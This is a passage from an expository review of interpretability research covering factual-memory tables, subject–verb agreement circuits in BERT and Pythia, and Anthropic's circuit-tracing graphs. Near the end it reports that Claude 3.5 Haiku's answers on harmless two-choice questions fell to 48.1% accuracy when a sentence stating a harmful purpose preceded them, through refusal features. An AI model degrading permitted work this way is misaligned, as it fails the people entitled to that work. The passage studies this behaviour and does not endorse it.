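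$$\alpha = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, W_V e$$

If the stored phrase doesn't suit the context, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the phrase has almost no effect. In the trained model, the gate opened at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", so some of what the table stores is wording rather than fact.

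Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters. In one, they removed 17 of the 72 routed experts in each layer and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter table. The model with the table did better on nearly every test, but its largest gains were not in recall. It scored 50.7 on TriviaQA and 19.4 on PopQA, two tests of factual recall, compared with 48.8 and 19.2 for the model without the table. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 55.9 compared with 50.9.

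Their explanation is that, with the table, the early layers don't have to assemble names. In an earlier analysis of an ordinary model, the vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented a country in the first few layers, then a title, and the person only at layer 6. With a table that recognises phrases, later layers can start on other work sooner. The vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without a table. However, the table couldn't replace the experts altogether. In smaller test models, the loss was lowest when the table held 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token, and it rose when the table held much more.

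Cheng and colleagues switched off only the table's output in the finished model to see what the model used it for. The model kept just 29–44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA lowest, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They warn that the model had never run without its table during training, which could add noise to the results, and they focused on these two groups because the difference was clearest there. The gap is also somewhat exaggerated because several of the reading tests are multiple-choice, so guessing preserves part of the score.

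They conclude that the table is the model's "primary repository" of factual knowledge. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that recall in this model depends on the table. If the table mainly recognises names, switching it off would remove information that later layers need to identify who a question is about, and recall would collapse even if those layers held the facts. A model also doesn't need such a table to store factual knowledge. The model without one, with the same number of parameters and the same training data, scored within two points of the model with the table on TriviaQA.

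## Subject–verb agreement: from attention maps to a circuit

A model has to memorise that the capital of France is Paris, because no other fact implies it. Grammar needs far less memorising, since one rule can cover an enormous number of sentences. An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject in number, even when another noun comes between them, as in "The key to the cabinets is" (not "are"). To follow this rule, a model has to identify whether the subject is singular or plural and move that information to the position where it predicts the verb. Only attention can move information between positions, so researchers looking for grammar in transformers started there.

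### Grammatical relations in attention maps

Linguists often describe a sentence as a set of links between words. In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" depends on "chased" as its subject, "cat" depends on "chased" as its direct object, and each "the" depends on its noun. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) checked whether any attention heads in BERT follow such links. BERT fills in masked words, so its heads can read in both directions. The version they used has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

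For each word, they treated the other word that each head attended to most as that head's prediction. They compared these predictions with links that annotators had marked in Wall Street Journal articles. Some links are easy to predict from distance alone, since "the" often comes right before its noun, so they also scored a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

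| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Correct | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" and its noun) | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

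The head for direct objects is the most striking, because BERT was trained without any labels for objects. The head for subjects, which matters most for agreement, is much less reliable. No single head did well across all relations, but a small classifier that combined the attention of all 144 heads with information about the words identified the right link 77% of the time.

With so many heads to choose from, one might match a relation by luck. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar test on larger models with 384 heads and included a BERT with random weights as a control. For direct objects, the best random head was right 12.9% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the best trained one, so luck can't explain the result. But whole-sentence trees built from one head's attention were hardly more accurate than trees that linked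 every word to its neighbour on the right.

Clark and colleagues also noticed that more than half of the attention in layers 6–10 went to a marker that separates passages of text. The direct-object head attends to this marker from most words that aren't nouns. The gradients suggest that changing the amount of attention on the marker would barely affect BERT's predictions, so Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to it when their usual function doesn't apply. A large attention weight therefore doesn't always mean that anything important is happening.

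### The dispute over attention as explanation

This worry was debated more generally in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention step before the prediction. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time. One network put much of its attention on the word "waste" in a film review and gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning clearly negative. Jain and Wallace found a different set of attention weights that favoured words such as "was" and led to the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

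One likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes information from different words before the attention step. The vector at "was" contains information about its neighbours, so it may not matter much which of these words the network attends to. In simpler models without this mixing, attention agreed much better with gradient-based estimates of each word's importance. On negative film reviews, the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.37 in the recurrent network.

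Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them, then searched for new weights separately for every review. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, and succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They also transferred weights to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights had therefore picked out words that were informative on their own. On two sets of news texts, however, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as learned attention, so the weights couldn't explain much there.

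*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism. A transformer has many heads in many layers and mixes its vectors repeatedly, so one head's attention pattern is even less informative by itself. The pattern also doesn't show what the head's output-value matrix copies, or whether later layers use the copy. Testing whether BERT uses head 8-10 to process objects requires an intervention.

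### Removing heads

The first removal experiments made attention heads look dispensable. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in a translation model one at a time. Translation quality changed significantly for only eight of the 96 heads that process the source sentence, and in four of those cases it improved. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could remove up to 40% of the heads together with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed more.

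In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) found that two of BERT's 144 heads linked words such as "agitated" to the person in that state. They also found that switching off certain heads could raise BERT's scores by up to 3.2 percentage points.

The evidence conflicts on whether the indispensable heads are the grammatical ones. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes pruning work in which the few remaining heads still tracked dependencies. But *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports a correlation of only 0.015 between a head's tendency to survive pruning and whether it has the kind of varied attention pattern that could reflect grammar.

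These experiments were a poor test of the question because they scored translation and inference. A model could lose the ability to choose between "is" and "are" and still correctly classify "A man is sleeping" as contradicting "A man is running". Other components may also compensate for a missing head, as a later section describes. A better test would remove components and measure a choice that depends directly on grammar.

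### Measuring agreement in Pythia

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons. They used pairs of phrases that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Most of their phrases were about people, as in "The guard near the doctors", and half of the nouns after the subject differed from it in number. At the last word of each phrase, they compared the model's probabilities for "is", "was" and "has" as the next word with those for "are", "were" and "have".

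Their measure is the agreement gap. For an original phrase and its partner with the other subject, it is

$$G = \text{average of}\ \log\frac{p(\text{verb that fits the original})}{p(\text{verb that fits the partner})}$$

The gap in log probability between the right and wrong verbs equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax's normalising term cancels. On 192 test pairs the intact model had a gap of 3.48, so the right verb was typically about $e^{3.48} \approx 32$ times as probable as the wrong one. When the input is the other member of the pair, the gap is −3.48, because the other verb is now more probable.

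Two scores measure how much of this preference depends on a set of components. For necessity, Yao and colleagues replaced the components' activity with its average over many phrases. For sufficiency, they replaced it with the activity from the partner phrase:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{averaged}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{partner}}}$$

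A necessity of 100% means that averaging leaves the model with no preference between the verbs. A sufficiency of 100% means that the swap changes the verb as much as changing the subject itself would. The final circuit contains 18 neurons and one attention head. Averaging them reduced the gap to 0.76, and swapping them reversed it to −2.29:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} = 83\%$$

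The two scores are close, as expected if a circuit adds some amount $c$ to the gap when it carries the right number, subtracts $c$ when it carries the wrong one and adds nothing at its average. Averaging then lowers the gap by $c$ and swapping lowers it by $2c$, so both scores equal $c/3.48$. A large difference between the scores would suggest that the average pushes the model towards one of the verbs or that the parts interact in a more complicated way.

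For comparison, Yao and colleagues treated the head and all the neurons in the same layers and positions as one large circuit. This circuit has 114,688 neurons, over 6,000 times as many as the small one, but its scores of 83% and 88% are each only five percentage points higher.

### From the subject to the verb

The circuit works in three stages. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns. Head L13H7 (head 7 of layer 13, counting from zero) then carries the subject's grammatical number to the last position, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 affect the choice of verb. They can act no earlier than layer 14, because in Pythia's parallel design the neurons in layer 13 don't receive the head's output. The table gives the average activity of five of the neurons.

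| Neuron | Position | Singular subject | Plural subject | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3793 in layer 5 | subject | −0.10 | 3.31 | detects plurals |
| 1535 in layer 12 | subject | −0.08 | 2.87 | detects plurals |
| 1160 in layer 14 | last | −0.06 | 2.88 | favours plural verbs |
| 4146 in layer 14 | last | 1.67 | −0.05 | favours singular verbs |
| 2511 in layer 15 | last | −0.05 | 1.36 | opposes plural verbs |

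The circuit has plural detectors at the subject but no singular ones. The ten neurons are about as inactive on "guard" as on verbs and adverbs, so singular seems to be the default. Early in training, before the model had learned agreement, it favored singular verbs after every subject.

Of the eight later neurons, three push the model towards the correct verb and five push it away. Averaging out those five widened the agreement gap by 24.7%, to about 4.3. Yao and colleagues don't explain why the model learned them. These five neurons may keep its predictions from becoming too confident, much as the last layer of GPT-2 small, according to Balogh, lowers the probability of some predictions that are already settled.

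L13H7 accounts for most of both scores. Alone, the head has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%, and including the 18 neurons adds 11 and 15 points. The plural detectors are still important, but the joint score leaves out their main contribution, which is their effect on the head, because overwriting the head's output removes that effect.

The evidence for those neurons comes from other tests. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by activity times gradient, which estimates each one's effect on the gap. The top 31 were enough to reach at least 50% necessity and sufficiency without directly changing any head. They also swapped individual neurons while holding L13H7's input from that position fixed. Any part of a neuron's effect that disappeared in this test must normally pass through the head. For most of the important earlier neurons in the finished model, the head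 was the main route.

The signal that the head carries is remarkably simple. Before its output matrix, L13H7 produces 256 numbers at the last position. The researchers trained a search method to find one direction $v$ in this space along which a swap would change the verb. Their intervention replaces only the component in that direction:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \big((z_{\text{partner}} - z)\cdot v\big)\, v$$

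where $z$ is the original vector and $v$ has length 1.

| Changed part of L13H7 | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| The direction $v$ | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −5% | −3% |

The single direction does slightly better than the whole head because the other 255 dimensions have a weak opposite effect. Searching for a direction can mislead because, as Makelov and colleagues showed, patching the chosen direction can open a path that the model doesn't normally use. That is unlikely to be the main explanation here, since replacing the whole head, which involves no search, has nearly the same effect, and averaging out the direction removes a preference the model already had.

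### Tests on other sentences

A circuit found with one kind of phrase might depend on that phrase's word order or vocabulary, so Yao and colleagues tested the same 18 neurons and attention head on other constructions.

| Phrase before the verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
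| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia (the WikiText collection) | 73% | 82% |

The circuit worked well on new inputs without refitting. Its sufficiency was 82% with 13 new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms, such as "runs" and "run". Adding words before the subject or adjectives inside the phrase also made little difference.

The Wikipedia test is somewhat less demanding than it sounds. Most of its 80 examples have a noun followed by a preposition, such as "The origins of Imagism", and closely resemble the phrases used to find the circuit. The researchers also wrote the partner phrases themselves and changed past-tense verbs to the present. The two relative clauses in the table are better evidence that the circuit generalizes.

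The circuit largely failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". A swap lowered the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, and the model would have needed −3.87 to behave as if the subject had changed. Sufficiency was therefore only

$$\frac{3.70 - 0.56}{3.70 + 3.87} = 42\%$$

The model still handles these sentences, as the gap of 3.70 shows, so other components must contribute more. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight later neurons are specific to predictions right after a noun phrase. If so, the circuit implements only part of the English agreement rule, and only at certain positions.

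### The mechanism changed after the model had learned agreement

Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved throughout training, so Yao and colleagues could look for the circuit at different stages. The model learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. At that point, it got both phrases right in 99.0% of pairs, with a gap of 3.21. At the end of training, it got 94.8% right, with a gap of 3.48, and its remaining errors were on phrases whose second noun had the opposite number. Much more had changed inside the model. In the table, each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

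| Training step | Subject neurons for 50% on both scores | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The model first relied on hundreds of subject neurons and two heads in layer 15, then gradually switched to a few dozen neurons and a head in layer 13. Many of the neurons stayed useful throughout. The ones that had fed L15H7 began to feed the later-emerging L13H7 as it took over.

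In ten smaller Pythia models trained from different random starting points, chance largely determined which head became the leading one for agreement. By the end of training, the leading heads were in different places, though always in the last third of the layers. After step 2,000, the leading head changed in six of the models, and the set of the top three changed in all ten. Two models had sudden setbacks during training, after which the number of neurons needed rose sharply again. One of these two lost much of its ability and then relearned agreement.

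At step 5,000, L15H7 was the main agreement head in the one-billion-parameter model. By the end of training it played little part in agreement, and no change in the model's behaviour had signalled the shift. The location of a circuit is therefore a finding about one checkpoint, and it needs checking again after further training.

### What the circuit leaves out

Yao and colleagues chose the 18 neurons partly by judgement. They started with an automatic ranking, added a few neurons that another method had suggested to reach 21 candidates, and then removed the three that mattered least. All 18 were among the top 35 in the automatic ranking, so the choice was not arbitrary, but someone else could reasonably have chosen a different set.

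The number 18 also isn't comparable with the roughly 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit for Llama 3.1. That circuit reproduced almost the whole preference, whereas Pythia's accounts for about four fifths of it and includes an attention head.

The circuit also omits some routes that carry grammatical number. L15H2 still scored 14% in the finished model. L13H7 reads partly from the preposition, where its effect is about half as large as at the subject. Some earlier head must have moved the number there, and neurons at that position respond to it. The circuit includes what L13H7 passes on from the preposition but not how the information got there.

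The most important omission is the first feed-forward layer. Yao and colleagues left it out because averaging its output at the subject did so much damage, raising the loss on the correct verb by 0.82 nats. Doing the same to layer 5 had almost no effect. They infer that the first layer may build the number feature, which their circuit would then only amplify and transport.

The loss alone can't show whether removing the layer mainly erased number or damaged several things at once. If the model lost all information about number and nothing else, the correct verb's share of the two forms' combined probability would fall from about 97% to 50%. That would raise the loss by $\ln(0.97/0.50) \approx 0.66$ nats, which is most of the observed rise, but broader damage could also explain it. Swapping this layer's output between "guard" and "guards" and measuring the agreement gap would be more informative.

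Embeddings also matter here, because "guard" and "guards" are separate tokens with separate vectors. Pythia's first feed-forward layer receives only the current token's embedding, so it can only transform information already in that embedding.

### Units shared between kinds of agreement

Other words in English must agree too, as in "these books" rather than "these book", and "the girl hurt herself" rather than "himself". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the same parts to handle different kinds of agreement. They ran seven models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, on 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence.

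A unit in this study is a single entry of the residual stream after some layer, not a neuron in a feed-forward layer. For each phenomenon, the researchers compared every unit's activity at the end of the correct and incorrect sentences and kept the 1% whose activity differed most reliably. They then measured how many of these units two phenomena shared. Two random selections would share about 1% of their units.

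| Kind of agreement | Overlap within the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 69% | 15–23% | 6–8% |
| Subject and verb | 40% | 15–23% | 6–8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent | 23% | 15–23% | 6–8% |

The ranges in the last two columns cover all three kinds. Most other categories that linguists use, such as rules for quantifiers, showed little or no such grouping, and no unit in any model responded to all 67 phenomena. The models therefore seem to have no general grammar unit, but agreement forms a recognisable group.

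It is harder to say how much of that overlap is about grammar. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced words in correct sentences so that the sentences stayed grammatical but had odd meanings. The units identified for these changes shared 13% with the agreement units, only slightly below the 15–23% range. The study also measures units at the end of the sentence, after any error, so some may react to a surprising sentence without helping to choose the verb.

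The removal tests also give less clear evidence than the overlaps. Zeroing a phenomenon's own units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. But when the researchers replaced the units' activity with an average value, the drops were 7.9 points for the phenomenon's own units and 5.8 for random ones. The effect of zeroing also varied between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. The researchers didn't remove only the units shared by two kinds of agreement and test both, which would show whether the models depend on shared parts.

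In Gemma, the overlap extends across languages. Russian and English shared about 10% of their agreement units, while Chinese and English shared 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement.

### Agreement heads in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared attention heads across 29 languages, using six models from five families. The languages differ in how much the verb changes with its subject. Spanish uses "hablo", "hablas" and "habla", while Swedish uses "talar" for every person, and English changes the verb only for "he", "she" and "it". They gave each model a prompt such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she" and the same prompt with a different pronoun, then patched one head at a time. Their main score is the share of the logit difference that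 a patch restores, which is the sufficiency score above applied to one head.

This gives a map of important heads for each language and pair of pronouns. Within a model, the maps were clearly similar across the languages that conjugate their verbs. Swedish uses the same verb form for every subject, so a patch has no difference between forms to restore. For comparisons that included such languages, the researchers measured only how much a patch raised the logit of the correct form. By this measure, the maps for languages that conjugate resembled each other more than they resembled the maps for languages that don't.

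The heads used for English looked more like those of conjugating languages when the prompt required "speaks" than when it required "speak". Gidi and colleagues conclude that models use the same heads for languages that require the same grammatical operation, and that having the same general type of grammar matters less.

That is plausible, but a weaker signal could produce part of the pattern. If changing the pronoun leaves the correct verb the same, patching may have little to restore. Small effects are noisier, and noisy maps correlate poorly even when the underlying heads are the same. The prompts also resemble grammar exercises more than ordinary text, and the study includes only cases in which the model gave the right form.

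The researchers also report that heads shared by two languages distributed their attention similarly, with a similarity of about 0.93. But they divided attention into only three parts: the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. "Everything else" gets 69% of attention in languages that conjugate and 76% in those that don't, so high similarity scores are easy to reach. Even the average profiles for conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which Gidi and colleagues present as a sharp contrast, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The difference in attention to the pronoun, 29% in languages that conjugate and 18% in those that don't, is more informative.

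### Why "attention handles syntax" is too simple

Gidi and colleagues patched only attention and say that feed-forward layers may read, transform or amplify what the heads carry. In Pythia, feed-forward neurons do strengthen the plural signal at the subject and turn it into a preference for certain verbs at the end. The head in between transmits what amounts to a single value. Without it, the subject's grammatical number can't reach the verb, but the head doesn't establish that "keys" is plural or that "are" is a plural verb.

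Studying attention alone would show that head L13H7 accounts for 67% of agreement, and studying subject neurons alone would show that 31 of them account for at least half. Both figures measure the same signal at successive points, so neither is a share of the grammar.

Attributing agreement to the feed-forward layers would be just as misleading. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched attention and feed-forward outputs separately, they found most of the units for agreement in the feed-forward outputs. Attention outputs contained most of the units for other phenomena, including the rule that "any" usually needs a negation and the link between a question word and the gap it leaves later in the sentence. They suggest that feed-forward layers handle local relations and attention handles distant ones. But a count of units can badly understate the role of a component like L13H7, whose contribution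 to agreement fits in a single direction. Agreement can also span a long relative clause, and in Pythia the same head carries the subject's number across it.

Agreement and factual recall are thus similar in that feed-forward layers process the subject before attention moves the result. They differ in what the early layers have to add. The model has to look up a name such as "Michael Jordan" as a whole, but the token "keys" already identifies a plural noun, and a few neurons that detect plurals can work for thousands of nouns.

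## Circuit graphs that hold attention fixed

Yao and colleagues assembled their agreement circuit partly by judgement. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general procedure from Anthropic for graphing the steps behind a single prediction. It breaks the feed-forward layers down into learned features and takes the attention patterns as given. This makes the graph computable, but the graph can't show why a head attended to one token and not another.

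### Replacing the feed-forward layers

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already built circuits from ordinary transcoders, each of which approximates one feed-forward layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

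$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the features' activities and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the layer's output. JumpReLU turns every number below a threshold into zero. Training penalises approximation errors, and also penalises feature activity so that few features are active at once. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

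Letting features write to later layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. The longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, and if the model itself does this, the shorter graph hides it.

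### Why the links are linear

To build a graph, the researchers run the prompt through the model and save every attention pattern and every number that normalisation divides by. They then treat these as constants, so the only operations left between one feature and the next are addition and multiplication by a fixed matrix.

Suppose a source feature $s$ at position $j$ has activity $a_s$ and adds the vector $d_s$, and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ responds to the vector $e_t$. With one attention layer between them, and leaving normalisation aside, the link is

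$$\text{link}_{s \to t} = a_s\Big([i=j]\;e_t \cdot d_s \;+\; \sum_h A^h_{ij}\; e_t \cdot W_{OV}^h\, d_s\Big)$$

where $[i=j]$ is 1 if the features are at the same position and 0 otherwise. With more layers in between, the bracket has one term for every route through heads and residual connections. A target's total input is the sum of its links, and one backward pass from the target gives all of them. The cost therefore grows with the number of active features, not the number of pairs.

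If attention weren't frozen, no fixed weight could describe the link from source to target. Suppose the source has an activity of 2, the head gives its position half of its attention, and $e_t \cdot W_{OV}\,d_s$ is 3. The link is then $2 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 3$, and with attention frozen, doubling the source's activity doubles the link to 6. In the real model, the source may also affect the key that the head reads. If doubling the activity raised the attention weight to 0.9, the target would receive $4 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 10.8$. The effect would also depend on every other token the head can attend to.

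Even a short prompt can have millions of links. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the links, scale each node's inputs to add up to 1 and put the results in a matrix $M$. The influence of one node on another along paths of every length is then

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers prune the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which the researchers group by hand. Arora and colleagues later traced circuits through ordinary neurons, which avoids training a transcoder.

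### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph, from the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with " Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group both raise the score of " Austin", partly through "say Austin" features. A weaker path runs from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features without passing through Texas.

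*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for identifying which of these links need attention. A link between two positions runs entirely through attention heads, because transcoder features read and write at a single position. A link within one position can also run directly through the residual stream. With the Texas features at "Dallas" and the output features at "is", the links divide as follows.

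| Link | Positions | Through attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | within "Dallas" | not necessarily |
| "capital" → "say a capital" | "capital" to "is" | entirely |
| Texas → "say Austin" | "Dallas" to "is" | entirely |
| Dallas → "say Austin" | "Dallas" to "is" | entirely |
| "say a capital" → "say Austin" | within "is" | not necessarily |

When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. But the graph doesn't show why attention heads at "is" read from "Dallas".

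Freezing attention also limits which explanations a graph can support. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in the 18-layer model, which gives " basketball" a probability of 65%. One path starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes several sports. The other starts at the name, promoting basketball and suppressing football. This fits the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, but a graph with fixed attention can't show whether the relation also affects where the heads attend, as Geva and colleagues proposed.

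### How well the replacement matches the model

The strictest test replaces every feed-forward output with the transcoder's approximation and lets the errors build up. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher if it included easier tokens. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 235 features active per token.

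The graphs use a corrected version called the local replacement model. At each layer and position, it adds back the difference between the real feed-forward output and the approximation. Its predictions then match the original model's exactly on that prompt, however good or bad the features are. Even a transcoder with no features would produce an exact match, because the correction would contain the whole feed-forward output.

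The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing links but no incoming ones. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started at error nodes. For the same prompt, ordinary transcoders reached only 37%. Error nodes can also hide the cause of a behavior. When a request for malware was written in scrambled words and capitals, Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

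Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on features to test whether the original model and its local replacement work in the same way, since matching outputs would not prove this. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over later layers, so longer paths in the graph are less reliable.

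Other groups have since rebuilt the method. Their versions reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 small.

### What the frozen patterns hide

Ameisen and colleagues give examples where fixing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". One is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but doesn't show that an induction head would attend there because "Aunt" came just before it. Elhage and colleagues could explain this step in their small models in 2021, so the newer method is worse in this respect.

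A graph that holds attention fixed leaves out even more of the computation for a multiple-choice question. Haiku answers B when asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C. The graph shows that a feature at the tokens after "(B)" promotes "B", but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

The intervention experiments on the graphs could not reveal such effects because they also kept the attention patterns from the original run. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend. Testing this would require letting the patterns change.

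The graphs also omit suppressed features. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. The researchers found this by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph for Michael Jordan alone would not include the suppressed features unless someone already knew to add them.

### Attention scores as pairs of features

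Four months later, Kamath and colleagues proposed a way to fill the gap. If sparse autoencoders rewrite the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a\,\beta_b\; f_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_b \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $\alpha_a$ is the activity of feature $f_a$ at the query position, and $\beta_b$ is the activity of $f_b$ at the key position. The feature pairs with the largest terms contribute most to the head's score for that key position. The attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions.

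Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carry each link. In a transcoder graph, a link can cross many layers. If a signal crosses five layers and can pass through any one of 12 heads or skip them all at each layer, it can take $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes, even ignoring stops at other positions. They therefore trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer and splits into one term per head. With this method, however, links through feed-forward layers are no longer exactly linear and may hold only near the prompt under study.

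For "Aunt Sally", the important heads seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers reduced the activity of the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common names for aunts instead.

These features at "Sally" depended on earlier heads that brought information from "Aunt". Those heads matched a first name with a preceding title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", so their scores depended on more than position. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

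In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features at the tokens for option B. Suppressing these features there and adding them to A or C shifted Haiku's answer to match. The researchers still couldn't say how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes kept them from tracing the computation further.

The clearest case for including attention comes from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if the question says red. Tracing back from the answers led to much the same features at "banana" in both prompts, and their small differences did not explain why the answers differed. However, different heads carried the signal in the two prompts. One group attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed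 the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention patterns would not show the comparison that decides the answer, because it treats those patterns as constants.

Pairs of features can also reduce a head's attention to a token. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence stating a harmful purpose came before the question. "Harm detection" features on the key side and "refusal" features on the query side lowered attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

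### From one example to a general rule

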